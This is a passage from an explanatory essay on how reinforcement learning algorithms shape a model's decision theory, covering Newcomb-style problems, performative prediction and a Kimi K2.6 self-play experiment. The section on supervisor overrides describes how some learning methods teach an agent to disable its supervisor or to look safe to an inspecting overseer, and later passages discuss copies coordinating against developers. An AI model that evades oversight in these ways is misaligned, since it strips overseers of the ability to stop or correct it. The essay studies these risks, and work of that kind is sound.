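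The driver's causal gain from driving on at the present junction is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of J, and the denominator is the average number of junctions he reaches per trip. The denominator is always positive, so the causal gain and the slope have the same sign.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One can model the predictor as a demon that tosses a coin, fills the closed box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. Over many rounds, a third of the agent's decisions would take place in a simulation. The causal advantage of taking one box is then ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by the average of 1.5 decisions per round gives $499,000, which is also the difference between the expected payoffs of always taking one box ($750,000)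 and always taking both ($251,000).

The theory has a weakness that another of their examples makes clear. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming new memories, makes the choice twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

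F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can treat this as a prediction made by sampling. On each of the two occasions, Theodora samples Dorothea's policy three times, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulated decisions and one real one, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being in a simulation. Her expected payoff is J = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

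| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff J | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Better than any nearby policy |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | The worst policy of all |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | The best policy of all |

Causal decision theory with these beliefs permits all three policies. It permits 0.36 because the slope of J is zero there, which gives Dorothea no reason to prefer either action, even though every other policy would earn her more. Policy gradient with all seven samples credited would do somewhat better, because the slightest disturbance would move it away from 0.36. A policy that started above 0.36 would climb to 0.88, but one that started below it would fall to 0 and stay there, like the policy in the two-room example that began by mostly pressing red.

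Cooper and colleagues also extend the theory to cases where the environment depends on the policy along a smooth curve that no finite number of simulations could produce. The agent then needs only beliefs that reproduce the curve's slope at its present policy. But they prove that the approach breaks down when a small change in the policy can cause a sudden jump in the environment. In some such problems, causal decision theory rejects the only ex ante optimal policy under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two mild conditions: the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

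Sudden jumps in J are a problem for gradient methods too. Suppose a predictor reads the policy's probabilities and puts 10 in the closed box only if the policy takes one box at least 90% of the time. With 5 in the open box, the best policy takes one box exactly 90% of the time and earns 10.5. But the slope of J is −5 everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient learner that starts at 95% would drop below 90% and end up always taking both boxes, which earns 5. Black-box selection avoids this problem because it would compare a policy at 90% with one at 89% and find that the first earns about ten more.

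They also show that the agent and its copies must randomise independently. In their example, a player may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor who has simulated the player puts $3 in whichever box the simulation did not take. If the player and the simulation each toss their own coin, choosing a box at random earns $0.50 on average. If they share a coin, a player who buys a box always gets the empty one, so the best policy is to buy neither. That policy is never consistent with causal decision theory, because a player who expects the simulation to refuse believes that $3 is in one of the boxes.

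An ordinary learner would get the shared-coin game right. It would lose $1 each time it took a box and nothing when it refused, so it would soon stop taking boxes. A causal reasoner gets the game wrong because it considers what a box would have held had it acted differently from its simulation, which the learner never does.

### Credit that stops too early

A decision can also lose credit when the algorithm stops counting rewards too soon after it. Suppose an agent plays Bell's version of Newcomb's problem over many rounds, and the predictor fills the closed box if the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking one box reduces the current round's reward by 5 and adds 10 to the next round's. A learner that credits each choice only with the current round's reward will learn to take both boxes. If the learner also credits each choice with the next round's reward, multiplied by a discount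 factor γ, the advantage of taking one box is 10γ − 5, which is positive when γ is above ½.

Kosoy makes the same point under Finnveden's post. When the predictor learns from past choices, an agent that gives enough weight to the future will learn to take one box, because doing so fills the box in later rounds. She thinks an agent that discounts the future steeply enough should take both boxes, because it really does prefer the immediate gain. Demski doesn't think impatience justifies taking both, because if the predictor could anticipate the agent's behaviour before the first round, an agent predictably inclined to take one box would earn more in that round too.

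Developers sometimes run a second selection process on top of the learning algorithm, and the two may count rewards over different periods. In *population-based training*, for instance, developers train many copies of a system in parallel and periodically replace the worst-performing copies with variants of the best, often changing settings such as the step size. The learning algorithm may credit each choice only with its immediate reward, while the selection process compares average rewards over thousands of rounds.

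The outer process and the inner algorithm can conflict, as the policy gradient learner from Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose that two copies start by taking one box 90% of the time, one with a step size of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. By the time the faster learner has fallen to 10%, as in the earlier run, the slower one still takes one box 87% of the time and earns 9.4 per round, against 5.5 for the faster one. The outer process would discard the faster learner and make variants of the slower one. Repeating this many times favours copies that learn less from the inner algorithm.

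Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a related conflict in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, which concerns systems that can change their own future inputs, as a recommender does when it alters its users' tastes. An algorithm that takes its inputs as given gives a system no incentive to exploit this influence, but they found that adding an outer loop such as population-based training could bring out that incentive. So a developer can't predict a system's behaviour in policy-dependent environments from its inner learning rule alone.

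### When a supervisor overrides the policy

A developer doesn't always want training to follow the full slope of J. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt study systems whose actions the environment sometimes replaces, for example when a human supervisor stops a robot before it does something dangerous. The replacement may depend on the whole policy, as when an overseer inspects a network's internal workings before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt ask which learning algorithms will teach a system to get around its supervisor.

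Suppose a robot can go straight down a corridor to a goal worth 10, but half the time a supervisor stops it and it earns nothing. If it first presses a button that disables the supervisor, it earns 9.

- Black-box selection compares the average rewards of 5 and 9, so it favours pressing the button.
- Q-learning, the standard value-based method, learns that moving forward in the corridor earns 10 whenever the robot actually does it. It puts the stopped runs down to the action "stop", and plans as though it will always get to move forward. It therefore values going straight at 10, and the robot leaves the button alone.
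- Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning that uses the next action in place of the best available one. If it uses the action that actually took place, it values going straight at 5 and presses the button. If it uses an action drawn from the policy, it values going straight at 10.

Langlois and Everitt prove general versions of these results. Black-box methods reach the best policy given the supervisor's interference, so they can reward a system both for avoiding supervision and for looking safe to an overseer who inspects it. Q-learning reaches the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. The version of Sarsa that uses actual next actions is in between, because it accounts for interference at later steps but not with the present action. The two versions of Sarsa respond to interference differently, although both learn from their own policy's choices. This contradicts earlier researchers'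 guess that the response depends on whether an algorithm learns from its own policy's choices or can learn from any behaviour, as Q-learning does.

A policy that ignores interference also has drawbacks. Q-learning won't teach a robot to protect its motors from wear that changes the effect of its commands. But an algorithm that misses part of the slope of J may be the safer choice for a developer who wants to be able to stop a system.

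### Scoring whole policies by their worst case

Some methods score whole policies, as black-box selection does, but not by their average return. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Kosoy helped develop, which lets an agent hold a set of possible models without assigning probabilities to them. At each step, the agent goes through a list of candidate policies, calculates each one's expected reward under the model that is worst for that policy, and follows the policy with the highest score. It chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem, the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, and a coordination game.

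The agent's rule for responding to observations comes close to what an updateless agent would need. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds their expected return to a running constant instead of discarding it. After tails in counterfactual mugging, that constant would include the heads payout, 5,000p. Adding the −50p still to come gives 4,950p. But the agent then rescales its models, which subtracts a constant. If the amount subtracted is the same for every policy, the agent still prefers to pay. If it is each policy's own constant, only the $100 loss is left, and the agent refuses. Aryal and colleagues didn't test counterfactual mugging, and in their Newcomb experiment the agent had nothing to update on.

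Judging policies by their worst case also leads the agent away from the policy with the highest J. In another experiment, an agent chose between two levers, and in "risky" worlds the lever that usually gave more reward occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent assumed that only 1% were, its median shortfall against the best policy was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian knew it, the shortfalls were 0.4 for the Bayesian and 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent was protecting itself against worlds that the distribution made rare. An updateless agent with that distribution as its prior would do so only if this reduced its average loss.

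The table compares the learning set-ups on problems where a predictor samples the policy once with a query that looks like a real request.

| Learning set-up | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging | Absent-minded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, crediting only the agent's own actions | Two boxes | Refuse | Drive on 2/3 of the time |
| Policy gradient, crediting the predictor's queries too | One box | Pay | Drive on 2/3 of the time |
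| Value-based learning that keeps exploring | Two boxes | Refuse | Drive on 2/3 of the time, if it settles |
| Black-box selection over many episodes | One box | Pay | Drive on 2/3 of the time |
| Policy gradient on the agent's own actions, inside population-based training | One box if the outer selection is strong enough | Pay if the outer selection is strong enough | Drive on 2/3 of the time |
| Worst-case planning with known payoffs, as in Aryal and colleagues | One box | Untested | Untested |

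## Rewards that depend on the policy in real training

Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are invented cases, and most training contains nothing like them. Pretraining uses text that people have already written. When a program checks a model's answer to a maths problem, the mark depends on the answer, not on how often the model gives it. In both cases the environment term (the part of the slope of J that comes from other parties responding to the policy) is zero. Rewards depend on the policy only when something that affects the reward responds to the policy, which can happen in at least four ways.

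| Source of dependence | What responds to the policy | When it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Training against copies | Other samples from the same model | In the same episode |
| Grading answers against each other | The scores of the other answers in the group | In the same training step |
| Retraining a learned judge | The judge's scores | At the next retraining |
| Deploying the system | People who learn how it behaves | Over weeks or months |

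Bell and colleagues think that most real cases are only partly like Newcomb's problem. Most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds to what the car does at that moment, and only some drivers respond to its reputation. When the response to the policy is weak, ordinary training can still favor the best policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 and the open box holds 5. If the closed box held only 4, the expected return would be J = 5 − p, where p is the probability of taking one box. Taking both boxes would then be the best policy, and policy gradient would also lead to it.

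### Copies, judges and people

A developer can train a system by having it play against itself, so that its opponent's moves come from its own policy. Bell and colleagues point out that in a symmetric game, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players who both follow it are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by switching alone. How good such an equilibrium is for the system depends on the game. In chess, one copy's win is the other's loss, so their average reward is always zero and they can gain nothing by cooperating. A coordination game between two copies can have the same payoffs as the two rooms with the red and blue buttons, and a learner can then get stuck on the worse option in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, self-play pushes the policy toward defection from almost any starting point, even though both copies would do better if they cooperated.

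Rewards from learned judges respond more slowly to changes in the policy. Developers often score a language model's answers with a *reward model*, a second network trained on human ratings of the first network's outputs. While the reward model stays fixed, an answer gets the same score however often the language model gives it. The score starts to depend on the policy when developers collect ratings of the new outputs and retrain the reward model. Suppose raters like a certain phrase but tire of it, so that a retrained reward model gives answers with the phrase a score of 1 − 2f, where f is the share of recent answers that used it, and gives other answers 0. The average score is f − 2f², which is highest at f = ¼. But the phrase still scores above 0 until f reaches ½, so a language model trained in small steps, with frequent updates to the reward model, will end up using it half the time,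 where its average score is 0. If the language model instead trains to completion against each fixed reward model, it will swing between always using the phrase and never using it.

People respond to deployed systems too. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars. They also give the example of recommender systems, where someone might want to watch a cat video but skip it because they expect watching it to fill their recommendations with more of the same. Whether a recommendation succeeds therefore depends on the recommender's policy as well as on the video.

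### Retraining after the world has adapted

Developers commonly deal with a changing world by collecting new data and retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this practice for models whose predictions change what they predict. Later research on performative reinforcement learning extends this work. If θ is a model and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results once the model is in use, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on D(θ). "Stable" and "optimal" mean the same for models as for policies, with loss in place of reward. The optimal model has the lowest performative risk, while a developer who retrains on fresh data will see no reason to change a stable one.

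The two can differ even in a small example. Suppose a bank forecasts that a share q of its borrowers will default, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher, which causes more defaults. The true default rate is 0.2 + 0.4q, and the forecast is scored by its squared error.

1. The bank starts with a forecast of 0.2, and 28% of borrowers default.
2. It retrains on this data and forecasts 0.28, and 31.2% default.
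3. It retrains again and forecasts 0.312, and 32.5% default.
4. The forecasts approach one third, where the default rate is also one third.

At that point the forecast is accurate, so more retraining changes nothing. But the average squared error is 0.2 + 0.2q², which is lowest when the bank forecasts no defaults. That forecast would be wrong about the fifth of borrowers who still default, but its average error would be 0.2, compared with 0.222 for the stable forecast, because fewer people would default. The bank can find this better forecast only by judging each forecast against the default rate it would cause.

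Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the bank's case, raising the forecast by one point raises defaults by only 0.4 points, so each round leaves 40% of the remaining gap to the stable forecast. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so the theorems do not apply directly to language models. Language-model training could still repeat the pattern they describe, in which each round improves the model on the latest data while its average result stays the same or gets worse.

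### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own copies

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether training a model in problems like Newcomb's would incline it towards CDT in general, including on abstract questions. A short research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, describes an August 2026 experiment that followed up on this question. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with rewards that depended on its policy.

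In a *twin prisoner's dilemma*, a model plays one round against another instance of itself with the same weights and prompt. The two cannot communicate. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, so each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

Suppose the model cooperates with probability p. Each copy then earns, on average,

J(p) = p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p.

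The slope of J is +1, so always cooperating is the best policy. A single sample earns 2p − 1 by cooperating and 2p by defecting, so it gains 1 by defecting whatever p is. The slope is the sum of an action term of −1 and an environment term of +2, which comes from the copy's greater tendency to cooperate. Policy gradient on a sample's own points includes only the action term.

The researchers wrote 32 prompts that present the game in different ways. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. None of the prompts uses words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. They chose the prompts so that Kimi's initial rate of cooperation would vary between them.

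At each training step the model produced 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it by the difference between this grade and the group's average grade. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so its grade is 24/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training reinforces each cooperating answer by −0.28, making it less likely, and each defecting answer by +0.85, making it more likely.

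The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged, for a total of 32 × 16 × 70 = 35,840 sampled answers. They trained only a small set of added weights and did not tune the training settings.

The note includes Kimi's reasoning on the fair-stall prompt at steps 1, 35 and 70. At step 1, Kimi notices that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does, but then decides that it is in effect choosing for both vendors and holds its price. It still holds at step 35. At step 70, it considers that identical players might coordinate, dismisses the idea because slashing is the dominant choice, and slashes.

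After this training, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times, in an open-ended question, what it thought the correct decision theory was. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also tested it on DTBench, a 2024 benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues that includes 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory. On 24 of these, Kimi's answer moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT. On 2 it moved the other way, and on one more it moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing with CDT. The net change was about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had agreed only with EDT.

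Only 3 of the 24 changed answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three involved a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating pays only if the other player does too) and three were abstract. So the change spread well beyond the kind of problem used in training. The counts use a single answer to each question, so some of the changes are probably due to chance, but chance alone would not produce 24 changes in one direction and 2 in the other.

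### Reading the result

In the comments under the note, one commenter asked whether the grading scheme had caused the result by subtracting the group average, since a group that all cooperates then gets the same scores as a group that all defects. The reply was that defectors outscore cooperators on the raw points too. At a cooperation rate of 90%, a cooperator expects 0.8 points and a defector 1.8. Subtracting the average only removes noise, as any baseline does.

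Another commenter objected that the game is no longer positive-sum if the model learns only from its score relative to the group, because these relative scores add up to zero whatever the policy. If they were the agent's utility, every policy would have the same J, and an updateless agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. So the claim that cooperating is best ex ante depends on taking the points stated in the prompt as the reward.

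The same commenters argued about the fall in average reward. With these payoffs J equals p, so when a policy goes from 90% cooperation to none, its average falls from 0.9 points to 0. One commenter thought this showed that the algorithm was badly broken, like a text predictor whose loss rises throughout training. A defender replied that standard theory predicts this result, because the algorithm improves the policy against fixed copies. The trained model does score higher than the original against any given opponent. Both descriptions are accurate, but the commenters disagree on whether J or success against a fixed opponent is the right measure.

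Half of the prompts offered a defector 10 points instead of 2. On these prompts the expected return is J = 9p − 8p², which is highest at p = 9/16, or about 56% cooperation. The average there is 2.5 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Training would have raised the average reward until cooperation fell to about 56%, so a developer who looked only at that part of training would have seen nothing wrong. The average reward would then have fallen as cooperation dropped further.

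It is also unclear whether EDT recommends cooperating here. Kimi's copies draw their answers separately, so one copy's choice is evidence about the other's only through what it reveals about p. An agent that knows its own p learns nothing from its choice, so EDT recommends defecting. If the agent thinks p is either 0 or 1 but does not know which, cooperating shows that the copy will cooperate too, so EDT recommends cooperating. If it thinks every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it expects the copy to cooperate two thirds of the time after cooperating itself, and one third of the time after defecting. Cooperating is then worth ⅓ of a point and defecting ⅔, so EDT again recommends defecting. Some commenters who favour functional decision theory thought that theory would probably recommend defecting here too. The researchers label the defecting answers "CDT", which fits the reasoning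 they quote, but defecting alone does not show which theory a model followed.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is also a limited test of updatelessness, because it gives the players nothing to update on before they choose. An updateless agent and an agent that updates but follows EDT might both cooperate. One commenter asked why the researchers had not used *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town. CDT and EDT both refuse to pay in town, because the rescue has already happened. A developer of DTBench, which the researchers had used, replied that the team wants to add updatelessness to it but has not made this a priority.

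Another commenter predicted that training on Parfit's hitchhiker would also push a model towards CDT. The arithmetic supports this prediction for behaviour. Let the rescue be worth 1,000 and the fare 100, and suppose the driver samples the policy once to predict whether the traveller will pay. If the traveller pays with probability p, the expected reward is J = 1,000p − 100p², which increases up to p = 1. Crediting only the decision in town gives an action term of −100p, so policy gradient trains the traveller to refuse. Only an experiment could show whether the model would then argue for CDT in general.

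The Kimi researchers claim less than their title might suggest. They say they have shown only that the effect is possible, in a very simplified environment designed to make it easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models directly on twin prisoner's dilemmas. In more general multi-agent training, they say, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier, although there could be much more training overall. Companies might also easily override the effect by training for the views they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect is in practice.

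Their other tests suggest that the change depends on context. Kimi said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi said no all 20 times both before and after. In its reasoning, it came to agree with LessWrong that cooperation is rational. So Kimi seems to have become more likely to argue for CDT while still being able to argue against it. It still answered just under 90% of the benchmark's knowledge questions correctly, and the researchers found at most a very weak loss of ability.

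### Sharing the reward

A small change to the reward, giving each copy the sum of both copies' points, would reverse the direction of training. Two cooperators would then get 2 each, a mixed pair would get −1 + 2 = 1 each, and two defectors would get 0. A sample would gain 1 by cooperating, whatever its copy does, and this gain equals the slope of J.

The two also match on the prompts with the larger temptation. Each member of a mixed pair gets 9 on those prompts, so compared with defecting, cooperating loses 7 against a cooperator and gains 9 against a defector. The average gain is 9(1 − p) − 7p = 9 − 16p, which is the slope of J. The match holds for any symmetric game between two copies, because a sample that receives both copies' points gets credit for its choice's effect on the copy, which is what the environment term measures. Crediting a predictor's query with the reward worked for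 the same reason.

In the comments, one of the experiment's defenders said that companies probably already use shared rewards when they train groups of cooperating agents, though no commenter gave evidence from inside a company. Another commenter was fairly sure that companies' multi-agent training does not straightforwardly reward an agent for sabotaging its copies. If so, the most common form of training with copies teaches cooperation.

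Training with a shared reward would not necessarily teach a different decision theory. Cooperating causes a higher reward when the reward is shared, so a model that follows CDT and knows about the sharing will cooperate too. One commenter argued that the shift would happen anyway, because the arguments in a model's training text for cooperating with a copy mostly come from EDT, FDT and updateless decision theory. Training would then strengthen those arguments, just as the Kimi experiment strengthened the argument from dominance. Another commenter thought a model could easily learn a simpler rule, such as thinking about each problem from its developer's point of view. The Kimi researchers did not report a run with shared rewards, but their design would suit one well, since they could keep the same 32 prompts and change only the grading.

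Selecting between whole models also favours cooperation when each model plays against itself. In *evolution strategies*, a developer makes many slightly different versions of a network's weights and moves the weights towards the versions that score best. If each version plays only against itself, one that cooperates 70% of the time earns 0.7 and one that cooperates 30% of the time earns 0.3, so cooperation spreads. If the versions play each other, defectors exploit cooperators and the advantage can disappear. A commenter suggested that something similar could happen between companies. If Kimi, Qwen and Gemma each work mostly with their own copies, customers may prefer the models that cooperate best, while training inside each company pushes against cooperation. The commenter asked which effect should be stronger in theory, and nobody gave a definite answer.

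### Whether developers would notice

Cooper and Oesterheld, together with Chi Nguyen, had explained the worry behind the Kimi experiment in a funding request on the grant site Manifund, *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*. They write that most reinforcement learning with several agents leads to CDT-like behaviour, and that AI companies by default think little about decision theory. Companies might therefore train their systems towards CDT "without being aware of it". They also propose the experiment, in which a language model is trained by self-play in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma and its stated opinions on decision theory are then measured.

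Their concern is partly that such a change would be hard to undo. A CDT agent that can influence its successors' decision theory will want them to follow something like CDT too, and becoming more intelligent need not change its mind. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen add that the same is true of other theories. They also think AI systems may shape people's views on decision theory, since most people know little about it and can ask a chatbot more easily than an expert. These arguments explain why the problem would matter if it arose, but they are weaker evidence that it will arise.

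Companies have commercial reasons to make their agents work well together, as a commenter under the Kimi note pointed out, so they might fix the problem without thinking about decision theory. Newer models also lean away from CDT when asked. One of DTBench's developers thinks this shows that companies have not yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. That is plausible, but the trend could also come from the models' training text or from companies training for such views directly.

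According to Manifund's request, companies could also train systems towards CDT on purpose to make them easier to control, because copies of a system that each followed CDT would find it harder to coordinate against their developers without communicating. The Kimi researchers make a similar point about badly misaligned systems, though they worry that such agents might also get into conflicts with each other that weaken a company's internal security.

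For a developer who does want to prevent the effect, the researchers sketch a contest between one team that tries to induce CDT and another that tries to stop it. The defending team could train the model to pick the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow, and then to follow that policy, which is close to Wei Dai's procedure. The researchers argue that this defense would defeat their own training, because a model that always cooperates gives the algorithm no defecting answers to reinforce. That is right for the prompts where defecting earns 2. Where it earns 10, a model following this rule would cooperate only 56% of the time, and its defecting answers would score higher and become more common.

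The researchers see the same difficulty if an attacking team raises the temptation to 4, which makes it best to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that cannot randomise reliably would drift towards defecting. They consider it dangerous to teach a model to randomise internally, so they suggest giving it an outside source of chance, such as a tool that returns a random number. Another option is to tell the model during training to reason by CDT, in the hope that it will treat its behaviour as a response to that instruction and stop when the instruction is removed. They warn that this could backfire by producing enough defection for training to reinforce.

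## What happens outside the training distribution

Training on a single game also moved Kimi's answers about predictors and stag hunts towards CDT. Those answers earned no reward either way, so the reward alone can't explain the change. Some writers conclude that training fixes a system's behaviour only on inputs like those it trained on. They think that calling the system updateless or updating predicts very little about its behaviour on other inputs until someone finds out how it works inside.

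The strongest argument for this view comes from the formula for J. A history that never occurs in training contributes nothing to J, so two policies that agree on every training history have the same J, however much they differ elsewhere. Policy gradient, value-based learning and black-box selection all rely on rewards from training episodes, and none of those rewards can favour either policy. Suppose the earlier agent, which sees 20 binary observations and picks one of two acts, is trained on 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible histories, and each has a single best act. Then 2 to the power of 1,047,576 policies tie for the highest J. Which of them training produces depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the order of the data, none of which J measures.

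### One record, several procedures

Suppose a developer watches a system play several decision problems and tries to work out which decision theory it follows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes the candidate theories by how they calculate expected utility on a causal graph of each problem. The graph has one node for the agent's decision and another for the rule that produces it.

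- EDT conditions on the decision and on whatever the agent has observed: E[U | decision, observations].
- CDT *intervenes* on the decision, which means setting it from outside and cutting its link to the rule: E[U | do(decision), observations]. The choice then carries no information about what a predictor foresaw.
- FDT intervenes on the rule and leaves the observations out: E[U | do(rule)]. It also treats every copy of the rule as changing together.

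Whether a decision theory conditions on observations is independent of how it weighs an option, so MacDermott and colleagues combine the two choices to get six theories. They compare them on Newcomb's problem, a version with transparent boxes, and a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. In the transparent version, the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that update average $11,000, while updateless agents average $990,010.

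| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The six theories produce only four patterns of choices, so a complete record of a system's choices on all three problems can't distinguish EDT from FDT with updating, or updateless EDT from ordinary FDT. MacDermott and colleagues note that updateless EDT and FDT seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. Each pattern also fits systems that follow no theory, such as a lookup table with three entries.

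Alex Turner doubts that researchers should call a trained system an agent. He considers "policy" an accurate name for the trained network and its rule for sampling outputs, which together map observations to probabilities. "Agent" suggests planning and the pursuit of goals. He notes that researchers were already using the word in 1995, long before anyone had studied what reward does to a large neural network, and compares them to a detective who calls one of the suspects "criminal". A policy may turn out to plan internally, and Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning does combine a pretrained model's abilities so that it pursues goals. But he thinks researchers should use "agent" only once they have evidence about how a particular policy works.

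How widely this objection applies depends on what counts as an agent. If an agent is something that learns a model of its surroundings, plans with it and carries out the plan, then the training process fits the definition better than the finished policy does, unless the policy can also learn from rewards within its context. If an agent is something that pursues a goal effectively in many unfamiliar environments, then a policy that works only in its training environment doesn't qualify. Under either definition, a training run can compare whole policies in advance and still produce a policy that makes no comparisons itself.

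Knowing that a system plans, and what its goals are, would still not be enough to predict its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume a system that maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its training environment. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments for five equally common kinds of patient. The first treatment helps two kinds and the second helps three, so the system prescribes the second. A developer then deploys it on patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that match all the training data. Under one, the second treatment now helps four kinds of patient and the first helps one, while under the other, the second helps two and the first helps four. The developer can't tell from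 the training data which model the system has learned.

They also prove that if the system knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, then an observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training record contains. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions. Information about the change also narrows it, but not always to a single decision. For example, when the share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, the bounds still allow either treatment, though they are loose and the system may be more predictable than they imply. The theorems assume that the system picks the best act given what it observes, so uncertainty about its decision theory adds to the uncertainty they describe.

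### When the odds change

Suppose black-box selection has trained a system to always pay in counterfactual mugging with a fair coin. If the system is updateless with respect to its training distribution, it will answer every request that looks like the training requests in the way that was best in training. It will still give heads a weight of one half after the frequency of heads changes, because that was the frequency in training.

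Let h be the true probability of heads in deployment. The policy of paying earns 10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100 dollars on average, and refusing earns nothing. Judged before the coin flip, paying is worthwhile only if h is above 100/10,100, or about 1%.

| Situation in deployment | Average result of always paying |
|---|---|
| Heads 50% of the time, as in training | +$4,950 |
| Heads 5% of the time | +$405 |
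| Heads 1% of the time | +$1 |
| Heads 0.5% of the time | −$49.50 |
| A stranger with no predictor tells the story | −$100 |

The case in the last row can occur without a coin toss. Anyone who can describe Omega convincingly can collect $100 from such a system, repeatedly. Suppose the system can't tell genuine requests from false ones, and a share s of the requests comes from a real Omega with a fair coin. Heads is as common as tails, so each genuine request comes with one $10,000 payout on average. Paying therefore earns an average of 10,000s − 100 dollars per request, which is a loss if more than 99% of requests are false. Strangers have more reason to make false requests once they hear that the system pays, so its policy can itself make such requests common enough for paying to lose money.

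An updateless agent would not have to make this mistake. If the developers had varied the odds in training and stated them in each prompt, the ex ante optimal policy would have been to pay only when the stated probability of heads was above 1%. The system loses money because its training contained only one value of h. The loss therefore comes from its starting probabilities, as it could in the case of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega.

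Agents that update can make the same kind of mistake. The earlier coin predictor, trained on coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time, assigns a probability of 0.82 to heads on the next flip after seeing one head. If every coin in deployment is fair, the correct probability is 0.5. Updating doesn't help, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the two kinds of coin that the predictor started with. Feder and Urbanke's transformer likewise kept its training prior on scrambled data.

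The difference between the two kinds of agent is easier to see when Omega keeps coming back. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an agent that pays Omega and meets it again a week later. Omega asks for another payment and explains that it is using the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives each side one half, so it pays again. After a year of weekly visits, it has paid $5,200 over one toss. Under its prior, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 per visit, provided that heads would also have brought a payout every week. An agent that updates on the toss would never have paid.

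### Three ways to generalise

A system that has learned to pay could carry the lesson over to new situations in at least three ways.

The system could pay *by habit*, because the request resembles the ones in training. Such a system doesn't represent the odds, so changing them makes no difference to what it does. Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe a similar case in *Open-minded updatelessness*. An agent that discovers a possibility it had never thought of is *closed-mindedly* updateless if it ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. They grant that this keeps the agent consistent over time, but think it clearly undesirable when the original prior left out something important.

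The system could also re-estimate the odds from its context and then choose a policy again. This resembles what Macé and colleagues call *open-mindedly* updateless, where the agent revises its prior and follows the policy it now thinks it should have committed to at the outset. The agent writes a new prior that includes the new possibility, which they stress is not Bayesian conditioning. A system trained only on fair coins might need to do the same, since a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule.

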